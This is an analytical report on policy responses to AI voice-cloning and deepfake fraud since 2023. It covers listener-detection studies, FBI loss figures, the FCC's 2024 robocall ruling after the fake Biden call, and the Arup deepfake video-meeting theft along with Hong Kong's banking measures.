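# Policy responses to AI voice-cloning and deepfake fraud since 2023

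## How the frauds work and what they are known to have cost

Voice cloning means generating speech that sounds like a particular person from a recording of that person. It is one kind of deepfake, which is audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something that did not happen. People who have lost the ability to speak can have a synthetic voice modelled on their own, and publishers use generated voices to narrate audiobooks. Since 2023, though, fraudsters have also used cloned voices and faked video to pose as relatives, company executives and public officials. The aim is usually money, but not always. In January 2024 a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary.

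Governments have responded in several ways. The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, ruled on robocalls that use AI voices. Legislators wrote criminal statutes, and payment regulators set rules on who bears a victim's loss. Lawmakers also proposed making the sellers of cloning tools liable and requiring marks on synthetic media. These measures apply to very different people, and whether any of them can work depends on how the fraud works.

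### From a recording to a voice

A voice-cloning system has two main parts, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025). An encoder, which is a neural network, turns a recording into a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds, regardless of the words spoken. A decoder then applies those characteristics to new material, producing audio of the target saying things the target never said.

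Software can produce new speech in a cloned voice in two ways. In text-to-speech, the user types a script and the system reads it out in the cloned voice. In voice conversion, the user supplies a recording of someone else talking, and the system keeps the words but changes the timbre to match the cloned voice. Typed text is enough for a fraudulent voicemail or a few seconds of sobbing, but a live conversation requires very quick typing or voice conversion fast enough to run during the call.

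The developer, who trains a generative model and decides whether and how to release it, bears almost all of the expense of voice cloning before a fraudster uses the model. Training uses a huge amount of recorded speech; *When voices can be cloned* gives the example of NaturalSpeech 2, which was trained on 44,000 hours of audio. Because such a model has learned from many speakers how voices vary, it can imitate a voice that was not in its training data without further training, which researchers call zero-shot cloning. By 2023, according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023), cloning a voice took between a few seconds and a few minutes of reference audio, and low-cost commercial services had made it available to anyone. ElevenLabs, the service behind the Biden robocall, offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

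News stories often give a more dramatic figure, that three seconds of speech are enough to produce a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker. The figure comes from tests by McAfee, a company that sells security software. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) repeats it. The match score doesn't measure what share of people would be fooled, which would require playing clones to listeners.

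### Whether listeners can tell

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports the best experiment of this sort. The researchers took recordings of 220 American speakers, cloned each voice with ElevenLabs' instant service from two short prompts, and had the clones say what the real speakers had said in other recordings. They recruited 604 listeners online and split them between two tasks.

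In the first task, 304 people heard two clips in a row, with different words in each, and judged whether the same person was speaking. They were not told that some voices were artificial. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same person" every time. When one of the two was a clone, the median was 83%. To check whether people simply tended to answer "same", the researchers also paired each speaker with the most similar-sounding other speaker in the collection, and the median fell to 11%. The clones therefore reproduced the identity of the voice, though not quite perfectly.

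The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones.

Listeners took about a third of the genuine recordings for fakes. In the laboratory, where half the clips were clones, they were right roughly 65% of the time when they judged a clip to be fake. Outside the laboratory, nearly every call that sounds like a daughter is from her. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one such call in a thousand is a clone. At these error rates, a parent who judged a call to be fake would be right about once in 540 times. Advice to "listen carefully" therefore asks people to act on a very unreliable judgment.

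Barrington and colleagues point out that their listeners were giving the voice their full attention, which people on an ordinary call may not do, so the real rate of deception could be higher. It could also be lower, because the voices in the test belonged to strangers and most of the clips lasted only a few seconds. The experiment did not measure how well a mother who has heard her child's voice for decades would detect a clone of it.

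Listeners were more accurate with longer clips and unscripted speech, so the researchers suggested asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. A follow-up with 30 listeners had similar results but was too small to separate the effects of length and spontaneity. Every listener correctly classified the same six recordings, all of which were real and full of mouth clicks and "ums". Five of the six were unscripted.

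Those small imperfections may strongly affect how real a voice sounds. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested 40 human voices against 40 clones, each built from about four minutes of speech, and removed breaths and other noises from both sets. Their 50 British listeners found that the clones could sound as real as the humans, but not more real, an effect that earlier researchers had reported for AI-generated faces. Brief training does not seem to help listeners detect clones. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, it changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not improve their answers. Both studies used clones from commercial tools of about 2024, and there is no reason to expect clones from current tools to be easier to detect.

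### Two calls

On 20 January 2023, Jennifer DeStefano of Scottsdale, Arizona, answered a call from an unknown number and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter, Brianna, sobbing. A man then threatened to harm the girl, according to Gizmodo's *Mom Recounts 'Terrorizing' Deepfake Kidnapping Scam in Gripping Testimony*. The callers wanted $50,000 in cash, and Courthouse News reports that they told DeStefano to bring it and get into a van with a bag over her head. Another mother reached DeStefano's husband, who had Brianna with him. DeStefano did not believe at first that Brianna was safe, because she was sure she had just spoken to her. "It wasn't just one statement. It was a conversation," she said in an account quoted by CBN.

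The police called it a probable prank and declined to investigate, since nobody had been kidnapped and she had sent no money. Five months later, on 13 June 2023, she testified to a US Senate subcommittee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) lists her among the witnesses as "Victim of AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam".

On 9 July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered a call and heard what sounded like her adult daughter crying. The voice said that she had hit a pregnant woman while texting at the wheel, and was using another phone because the authorities had taken hers. Brightwell paid and lost $15,000, according to FOX 13 News' *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*. In a second call, she was told that the unborn child had died and that the family would agree not to sue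 if she paid a further sum about twice as large. Her grandson then got the real daughter on the line, as The Nightly's *Sharon Brightwell* recounts. The family suspects that the callers took the voice from videos on the daughter's social media.

Neither story comes with proof that AI was involved. The evidence is that a mother recognised the voice and that the person it belonged to had not made the call. Fraudsters were running the "grandparent scam" long before voice cloning existed, using only a crying stranger to fool a frightened listener. Two public registers of AI incidents describe the Brightwell case differently. The AI Incident Database's *Sharon Brightwell* lists a "purportedly" cloned voice and an "alleged" scam, while the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025) treats the use of AI as fact. The first better reflects what is known. Cloning is a likely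 explanation because it is cheap and convincing, but the same doubt about whether AI was used applies to every statistic based on victims' reports.

The script has hardly changed since. In May 2026 a mother in Martinez, California, heard what sounded like her daughter in a panic, spent five hours obeying a man who claimed to speak for a drug cartel, and wired $5,400 to Mexico. Arshad reports that the daughter was at work the whole time.

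### What the FBI counted

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) comes closest to an official measure of the losses. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims file reports online, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) carried the label "AI Related", and they accounted for $893,346,472 (4.3%) of the losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly double the average for all complaints.

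The money is very unevenly spread.

| Type of fraud | AI-linked loss | Share of all AI-linked loss | AI-linked share of that type's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | 70.7% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $19.5 million | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $19.0 million | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Family-distress calls (a kind of confidence fraud) | over $5 million | about 0.6% | no total given |
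| Employment | $12.6 million | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| All AI-linked complaints | $893.3 million | 100% | 4.3% |

Investment fraud is by far the largest category of AI-linked fraud. The FBI says swindlers use AI to run thousands of differently worded conversations at once, and promote fake investment clubs with generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a transfer, is second. There were only 135 AI-linked complaints about it, but the average loss was about $224,000.

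Distress calls like those DeStefano and Brightwell received account for well under 1% of the total. The $5 million attributed to them equals about 330 losses the size of Brightwell's, and even that may be too high a figure for AI fraud, because the FBI includes it in its chapter on AI without stating that every call involved a clone. Yet public warnings lead with these calls. When AARP, the American association for older people, summarised the FBI's figures, it put "family in distress" calls first among its examples of AI fraud. The *Summer Scams Series* from the Florida Attorney General's office opened a run of alerts on technology with AI voice scams and the story of a mother and a faked kidnapping. The calls get this attention because they are cruel and anyone with a family can imagine receiving one. Money is also a poor measure of the harm they do, since DeStefano lost none. But a government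 trying to reduce the dollars lost to AI-linked fraud would not start with these calls.

The $893 million may be too high. The FBI defines "AI Related" to mean that the information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence. That would include somebody who lost savings to a website advertising an "AI trading bot", even if the scheme used no AI, and a victim who merely suspected a clone. The label also covers chatbots that write emails and romantic messages, as well as cloned voices and faked faces, so the figure does not measure deepfake fraud alone, and the FBI does not report that part separately.

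The figure may also be too low, because victims who did not notice the AI have no reason to mention it. The FBI argues this by comparing the $632 million with the more than $8 billion that people lost to investment scams of every kind, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraud did not use AI.

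Many victims never file a federal complaint. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, estimated 2025 scam losses at about $68 billion and found that only 13% of victims had told the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. Arshad adds, from the same survey, that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. That is far above the 2.2% of complaints in the FBI's data, but both figures depend on what victims noticed or guessed. Multiplying 12% by $68 billion would not give a sound estimate of losses to AI scams, because the typical scam in the survey cost $500 and a few very large ones account for much of the money.

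*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America puts losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the Federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's. The $6.3 billion therefore looks like the FBI's figure scaled up for under-reporting, in which case it would carry over any errors in labelling fraud as AI-enabled.

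The AI-linked complaints that the FBI lists by type of crime total 13,496, with losses of about $799 million. That leaves nearly 9,000 complaints and about $95 million in losses with no type, although the FBI states that every complaint has exactly one. It does not explain the discrepancy. Almost any explanation would leave the ranking of the frauds unchanged, but their shares in the table could move by several percentage points.

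These figures cannot show whether the problem is growing, because the FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024. Total reported losses rose by 26% from 2024 to 2025, but the data neither support nor exclude AI as a cause of the increase. The FBI published this first count in April 2026, more than two years after the Federal Communications Commission ruled on AI voices in robocalls, so governments that acted in those years did so without a federal tally of the losses.

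### Where a rule can act

A fraud like the one against Brightwell passes through several hands, and a rule can take hold at five points.

The phone call is the point closest to the victim at which policy can intervene. A regulator can restrict calls that use an artificial voice, or require phone companies to trace and block them. These rules can't stop frauds that arrive some other way. Gallup found that 15% of all scams in 2025 began with a phone call, although 45% involved one at some stage. The investment schemes that make up most of the AI-linked losses recorded by the FBI tend to start with an advertisement or a message.

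The next step is the payment, which in most of these cases the victim is deceived into making personally. This is called authorised payment fraud, and the bank's usual check, whether the real customer is giving the instruction, does not catch it. An employee of the engineering firm Arup sent thieves about $25.6 million this way after a video call with faked colleagues. Rules can require banks to delay or question a transfer, or to refund the victim. Such rules are limited when cryptocurrency is involved, because a bank has little power over money once it has left for an exchange. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for $659 million of the $893 million.

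Third, criminal law punishes end misuse, meaning the use of a tool to deceive or steal rather than making or offering the tool, so it depends on somebody finding the offender. DeStefano's local police did not look for the offender. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia, some of them using trafficked people as forced labour, and American or British statutes are hard to enforce against a compound there.

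The tool provider is the company that offers the voice cloning or video generation an offender uses. It may have trained the model itself, as ElevenLabs does, or it may rent or repackage someone else's. A law could require the provider to check that the person being cloned has agreed, to know who its customers are, or to pay when it knew or had reason to know what a customer was doing.

The last point where rules can apply is the model and its developer. These rules concern what the system can do on release, such as whether it can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, or whether its output carries a watermark, a signal that software can detect and people do not notice. They have to take effect before release if the model is open-weight, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it outside the developer's control. Partial coverage is also a weakness. Barrington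 and colleagues expected that if only some voice generators added watermarks, scammers would move to the ones without.

The first three kinds of rules can all succeed without developers changing anything. A response should count as having reached developers only if the law places a duty on them and not only on their users, they change what they build or release, and an authority enforces the duty. A company may add a consent check after bad publicity even though no law requires it, which is a real change, but one it can reverse the next quarter. A legislature may also impose a duty that nobody enforces. A duty on tool providers counts in full only where the provider also trained the model. Otherwise it reaches developers through their customers' demands, if at all.

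Legislators certainly knew about the frauds, but it is harder to establish whether the frauds caused a given response. Senator Jon Ossoff opened the June 2023 hearing by telling colleagues that AI-enabled scams now threatened American families, and *Sen. Ossoff Convenes Hearing on Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Human Rights*, from his office, shows him introducing DeStefano's case immediately afterwards. But the same statement also covered civil rights, criminal justice, privacy and the future of work, so the hearing is evidence only of awareness. To show that the frauds caused a response, we would need a regulator, a bill's sponsor or a company to have given them as the reason for it.

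## The FCC ruling on AI voices in phone calls

The best-known American response to voice cloning is the ruling that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued on 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire. The FCC had begun considering the issue two months before the robocall. The ruling did not ban AI voices in robocalls, though many people understood it that way. The robocall and the cases that followed it show how far telephone law can reach when investigators find everyone involved.

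### The New Hampshire robocall

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, wrote the script. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which draws on subpoenaed emails and an interview with Kramer, he sent it on 20 January 2024 to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician cloned Biden's voice with ElevenLabs' software and returned two versions of the recording the same day. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

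The message included the word "malarkey", which Kramer considered Biden's catchphrase. It told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and warned that voting in Tuesday's primary would only help the Republicans. Voting in the primary does not prevent anyone from voting in November.

Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, and gave it a list of likely Democratic voters. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of a sister company, Life Corporation, which passed the calls to telephone carriers. Lingo Telecom was the first carrier to handle some of them. The companies had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening.

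Kramer also spoofed the caller ID, so the calls appeared to come from the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was treasurer of a group urging Democrats to write Biden's name on the ballot. Kramer told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local number. The recording also gave this number to anyone who wanted no more calls, so the former chair, who had nothing to do with the scheme, spent that evening and the next day explaining it to confused voters.

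Kramer assured the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call, but within ten days an industry group that tracks illegal calls from carrier to carrier had traced the calls to Lingo. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his part three days later. He said he had wanted to warn the country about AI, but the FCC found that he had intended to deprive people of their vote.

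The call used the same methods as the frauds, combining a trusted voice with a familiar number, but its purpose was to keep voters at home rather than to get money from them.

### What the Commission decided

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 prohibits calls to a home line that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to deliver a message, unless the person called has given prior express consent. A similar clause covers mobile phones and emergency lines. Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded", so once software could hold a conversation, a company might claim that such a system was equivalent to a live agent and was not playing a recording.

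*Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, the FCC's Declaratory Ruling of 8 February 2024, ruled out that argument. A declaratory ruling explains how existing law applies, and this one did so in three steps.

The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is "artificial" because no person is speaking the message, and it cited a federal appeals court that had described the term in much the same way in 2023. It also concluded that a call on which AI plays a stored message uses a "prerecorded" voice. In 2020 the FCC had decided that the Act covers "soundboard" calls, on which a worker answers the person called by clicking on recorded clips. It applied the same reasoning to software that talks to people in a voice copied from a real person.

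A caller who uses an AI voice therefore needs the same consent as one who uses an ordinary recording. If the call advertises something, the consent must be in writing. The message must begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call, and advertising messages must offer a way to opt out of further ones. Under the Act, these rules apply even to a single call dialled by hand if the voice is artificial.

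There are exceptions for emergencies and for types of call the FCC has exempted. The most important exemption for politics dates from 1992 and covers noncommercial calls to home landlines. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the conditions: no more than three calls in 30 days, an automated opt-out and a do-not-call list. A campaign can therefore send a recorded message to a home landline without consent, but it needs consent to send one to a mobile phone.

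The FCC can fine callers who break the Act, and state attorneys general can sue them. The person called can also sue, for $500 per illegal call or the actual loss if that is greater, and a court can triple the award if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly. In a press release, the FCC (2024) said that state attorneys general could already pursue the fraud that a call was used to commit, and that the ruling also let them pursue the use of the AI voice itself.

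The idea of a ban spread from that press release's headline, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". The next day, the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that such calls remain legal within the Act's limits. Another firm, Squire Patton Boggs (2024), also told clients that the ruling did not ban AI. A pharmacy can still use a synthetic voice to remind a customer about a prescription if the customer has agreed to such calls.

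The Act covered the Biden robocall even without the ruling, because Kramer's message was a recording and therefore "prerecorded" no matter how the voice was produced. The FCC had already fined two men about $5.1 million under the same Act for robocalls in 2020 that falsely warned voters in majority-Black areas about voting by mail. The ruling settled the status of AI voices that speak live, as a fraudster's clone would when talking to a frightened parent.

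### The inquiry before the robocall

The FCC had published an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023. The agency wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall within the existing prohibition, and asked for comments. Twenty-six state attorneys general replied on 16 January 2024, five days before the robocall, that any AI-generated human voice should count as artificial. No commenter opposed the conclusion the FCC eventually reached.

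Kramer's later claim that without him "these regulations would have never changed" is doubtful, because the FCC had already stated its likely answer before the robocall and there was no organised opposition to it. The robocall probably made the agency move faster. The commissioners adopted the ruling twelve days afterwards and cited the robocall in it, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs thought they had acted quickly partly because of recent events.

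There is stronger evidence that the frauds led to the ruling, because two commissioners gave them as a reason for acting. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, said in her statement on the ruling that the November inquiry had asked about scams that mimic "the voices of those we know". She also described grandparents who sent money because they believed they were hearing a grandchild. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks cited a CNN report of a fake kidnapping that matches Jennifer DeStefano's account.

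### What happened to Kramer and the carriers

The FCC proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer in May 2024, its first involving generative AI according to Fortune (2024), and imposed it that September. It charged him with spoofing under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, not under the TCPA. The 2009 Act forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. Staff checked 3,000 of the calls, and the commissioners set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, then doubled it because his conduct was serious.

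The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive, and as one reason for a heavier penalty. But he would have broken the same law if he had hired a good impressionist and used the same false number.

He never contested the fine, and there is no public sign that he has paid it. In June 2025 officials said that it still stood, according to WMUR's *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls* (2025). The FCC cannot sue to collect a fine itself and has to refer the case to the Justice Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that illegal robocallers rarely pay. Between January 2018 and November 2023 the FCC referred nine cases, and the department actively pursued collection in two. The department did recover $9.9 million from one Idaho spoofer in 2024.

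The FCC first sought $2 million from Lingo for breaking the rules on caller-ID authentication, then settled in August 2024 for $1 million, which Lingo paid. Under those rules, the carrier where a call begins vouches for the displayed number by attaching a digital signature, which also indicates how sure the carrier is. Later carriers can check the signature. The system, called STIR/SHAKEN, works only on networks that use internet technology, and its reliability depends on how well the first carrier knows its customer.

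To address that weakness, Lingo agreed in the settlement to follow the authentication rules strictly, check its customers' identities more thoroughly, and check the companies that passed calls to it. These terms would help against any spoofed call, since a carrier can verify a customer's right to use a number without knowing anything about the voice.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, on more than two dozen charges of felony voter suppression and misdemeanour impersonation of a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was meaningless because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it. In June 2025 a Belknap County jury acquitted him on all charges (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had admitted arranging the calls, so the dispute was over whether they amounted to these crimes.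 Because juries do not give reasons, the verdict does not show which part of the case failed.

In the remaining case, three voters and the League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting-rights group, filed a civil suit against Kramer, Lingo, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation in March 2024. The three companies settled. Kramer never appeared, so the federal court entered a default judgment against him under the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA and two state laws on political messages. It awarded damages to the three voters and permanently barred him from similar robocalls anywhere in the country.

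This was the only proceeding to establish that Kramer had violated the TCPA. It is a weak precedent on AI voices because nobody argued the other side and the message was a recording in any case.

### Attempts to extend the ruling and to weaken it

In August 2024 the FCC proposed further rules for AI-generated calls in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which has the same title as the February ruling. The law firm Akin Gump summarizes the main rules in *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*. Callers would have to disclose at the start of a call that the voice was AI-generated, and warn people that their consent to automated calls might include AI calls. People with disabilities who use AI to speak on the phone would be exempt from the restrictions on artificial voices.

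The FCC appears never to have adopted these rules. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service described a pending bill that would require disclosure when robocalls use AI to imitate a human, which suggests that no such requirement existed. Disclosure would have helped people deal with honest companies, but a thief posing as a grandson would not have disclosed that he was using AI.

The ruling became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute about junk faxes, that a district court hearing a TCPA lawsuit does not have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the Act. A judge can now decide independently whether a cloned voice is "artificial". Most would probably agree with the FCC that it is, because that is what the word ordinarily means. Cases in which software alters a live human's voice are harder, and the FCC's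 opinion no longer settles them.

On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, challenged the ruling more directly by asking the FCC to let callers make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones with recorded or AI voices and without consent. Four days later the agency invited comments in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, and there has been no sign of a decision since.

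Club for Growth argues that the present rules restrict political speech, and that mobile phones should have the same exemption as landlines, with the same limit of three calls in 30 days. Its complaint about consistency is reasonable. Swenson (2026) reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the group also says AI would let campaigns reach voters in more languages. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objects that removing the consent requirement would weaken a major deterrent shortly before an election. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

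Granting the petition would remove the consent requirement for the type of call that made the 2024 ruling famous. A repeat of Kramer's call would still be illegal, because he lied about the number it came from and the laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would remain. Granting the petition would also let campaigns use AI systems that converse with voters, and a false promise in one of those conversations would be much harder to discover than one in a recording sent to thousands of people.

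### A cloned grandchild calling from abroad

Suppose a woman in Ohio answers her mobile phone and hears a clone of her grandson's voice, made from his videos. The caller, who is in another country, pretends to be the grandson and says he is in jail and needs $9,000 for bail. The number on her screen has a local area code.

Almost everything about this call was already illegal before February 2024. Taking money by deception is fraud, and displaying a false number to do so violates the Truth in Caller ID Act. Under the ruling, the caller also broke the law by using an artificial voice without the grandmother's consent. She could sue for that even if she had sent no money, and Ohio's attorney general could pursue it without proving the fraud.

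Even this addition depends on how the caller produced the voice. If he typed his answers and software read them out, the FCC's reasoning applies easily, since no person was speaking. Voice conversion is less clear, because the caller speaks every word himself. The FCC's conclusion about software that makes it seem "as though that person is speaking on the call" could cover it, and Inside Global Tech (2024) reads the ruling as covering artificial voices that a live agent controls. But a defendant could argue that a person was speaking the whole time.

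A consent requirement is also poorly suited to preventing this crime. The FCC argued that it gives people either the right not to receive AI-voice calls or the knowledge that they should be cautious about them. That makes sense for telemarketing, but the grandmother does not know she is hearing an artificial voice, so she has no reason to ask whether she agreed to hear one.

Finding the caller is the greatest difficulty. The Congressional Research Service notes that many fraudulent robocalls come from overseas, beyond the reach of American enforcement. Kramer was comparatively easy to find because he lived in the United States, hired American companies that answered subpoenas, and sent thousands of people the same recording. A thief who calls one victim at a time leaves far less evidence, and investigators tracing the call may lose the trail at a foreign carrier.

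Regulators can usually hope to find the American carrier that let the call into the country. The law already requires carriers to verify who their customers are, authenticate numbers, block calls that claim to come from numbers that should never make any, such as 911, and describe their precautions in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. The FCC can remove a carrier from the database, and other carriers are then barred from accepting its calls. Removal threatens the carrier's whole business, and the FCC can do it without having to collect a fine.

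Some of the FCC's proposals in 2026 would make these duties stricter. In May the FCC (2026) asked for comments on what carriers must learn about customers before letting them make calls, and on penalties for carriers that don't comply. It has also proposed tighter rules for the database and public scores for how well each carrier protects people from robocalls. For the woman in Ohio, such measures are more promising than the ruling on AI voices, because they could stop the call before anyone had to identify the caller. But carriers find suspicious traffic largely by its pattern, so they may miss a scammer who makes only a few calls a day from an ordinary-looking number.

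The ruling places no duty on the company whose software made the voice, so ElevenLabs could keep offering the same product without violating it. The TCPA restricts whoever makes a call, and ElevenLabs made none. The order against Kramer mentions the company only as the owner of the website where the magician produced the recording, and the voters did not sue it. The FCC does sometimes treat a person who never dialled a number as the caller, if that person was closely enough involved in placing the call. Kramer met that test because he supplied the recording, the list, the time and the false number. A company that sells voice software to the public, without knowing whom its customers will call, falls well short of it.

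## Banks, payment rules and the Hong Kong video-call theft

In January 2024 thieves used messages and a video meeting to get a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, to make 15 transfers to five local accounts. The company lost about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). Telephone rules did not cover these contacts, but the thieves still needed a bank to move the money. Fraudsters can easily switch from phone calls to WhatsApp, or from one voice generator to another, but a theft of this kind always ends with a payment, so several governments have concentrated on banks.

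### The Arup theft

The fraud began in mid-January with a message that seemed to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain. The message told the employee that the company had to make a secret transaction, according to SCMP's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first. He put his doubts aside after he joined a video meeting and saw people he took for the finance chief and other colleagues.

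According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions about investments and transfers, then left in a hurry. The thieves kept up the pretence through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, and the employee made all 15 transfers within a week. Dezeen reports that he discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. The money was gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January.

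Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent, told reporters in February 2024 that the thieves had recorded the video for the meeting beforehand, using footage and audio of the real executives from YouTube, and that it involved no dialogue with the victim (reported by HKFP). Hong Kong's secretary for security, Tang Ping-keung, confirmed this in June 2024 in *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator. He added that the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

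The scammers hurried the call because one unexpected question would probably have exposed the fraud. Another officer told The Standard that employees rarely interrupt their bosses, and that scammers pretend to be swamped with work so that victims don't ask for clarification. A similar theft followed in May 2024, when a trading company's employee spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting with a fake finance chief and sent almost HK$4 million. The police believe that this thief also played altered footage.

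The number of fake participants is less certain. Chan said everyone except the victim was an impersonation, and The Standard describes a meeting of four to six staff. But the newspaper also reports that the thieves told other employees to attend, and Tang mentioned faked footage only of the finance chief. Chan's statement is the most direct, so the victim was probably the only real person on the call.

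The police do not appear to have arrested anyone. RTTNews' *Hong Kong-Based Multinational Company Loses $25 Mln In Deepfake Scam* reported six arrests, but the police said in February 2024 that they had made none, and Tang said in June that the investigation was continuing. Tang's reply mentions nine arrests, but those were in an earlier case, in which a gang used face-swapping software to apply for loans under stolen identities. Ma's *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts linked to HK$214 million* describes a third case, in which criminals posing as a chief executive took HK$134 million from a multinational. There is no public sign that Arup has recovered any money. The company said only that its finances and operations had not suffered and that nobody had broken into its systems.

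### Hong Kong's response

Hong Kong has not created a separate offence of deepfake fraud. Its ordinary fraud offence carries up to 14 years in prison whatever tools the offender used, and Tang told legislators in 2024 that most laws against crime in the physical world also apply online. In June 2026, the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11* again cited existing laws in answer to a legislator's question about scam advertisements with deepfaked celebrities. In July, another government reply called AI "merely one of the tools or means" of committing blackmail.

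The position may be softening. That same month, the government said in *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026), a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, that it would consider dedicated legislation on the risks of new technologies such as AI. A working group is looking for gaps in existing laws, and a committee of the Law Reform Commission is studying crimes that computers make easier, possibly including deepfake offences. It is hard to see how a new offence would have helped Arup, though, because the police already had a serious charge available but nobody to bring it against.

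The government has done more about the accounts that receive stolen money. A thief abroad usually needs local people to sell or lend their bank accounts, known in Hong Kong as stooge accounts. In the first eight months of 2025 the police arrested 4,906 people for fraud and money laundering, about 70% of them holders of such accounts, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9* of October 2025. Courts had also lengthened the sentences of 169 account holders by 10% to more than 30%.

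The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) requires the banks it supervises to use Scameter, a police database of suspicious accounts, phone numbers and websites, to warn customers before they pay. A law that took effect in November 2025 lets banks tell each other about suspicious personal accounts as well as corporate ones, although participation is voluntary and the HKMA planned to start with ten banks. The police also look for people who are already paying scammers and try to persuade them to stop. They say this scheme prevented 7,987 frauds and saved more than HK$780 million between May 2023 and March 2026. That is less than a tenth of what Hong Kong lost to fraud in 2025 alone.

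None of those measures is specific to deepfakes, and some began before the Arup theft. Deepfakes did prompt the guidance the HKMA sent to banks in August 2025. HKMA's *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025) added "Deepfake detection" to existing advice on logging in, switching off unused functions and cancelling suspicious payments. An annex, *Good Practices for Countering Deepfake Attacks* (2025), suggests that banks consider making their apps take pictures directly from the phone's camera, so that a criminal cannot feed in a prepared video, and asking customers to perform random movements. It also suggests using software to compare faces and backgrounds across applications and having trained staff examine doubtful cases.

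The HKMA reported that banks using these methods had improved their detection of sophisticated live deepfake attacks "by more than 95% in number". This seems to mean that they caught nearly twice as many attacks as before. The total number of attacks is unknown, so the figure does not show what share of them the banks caught.

Banks have been testing detectors in the HKMA's sandbox programme. The HKMA selected 27 projects from 20 banks for the second round (HKMA, 2025). One participant, Ping An Digital Bank, announced in October 2026 that its system had detected fake faces in customers' selfies with more than 96% accuracy (LiveNews.co.nz, *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA’s Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort*, 2026). The bank did not say how many genuine customers the system wrongly flagged.

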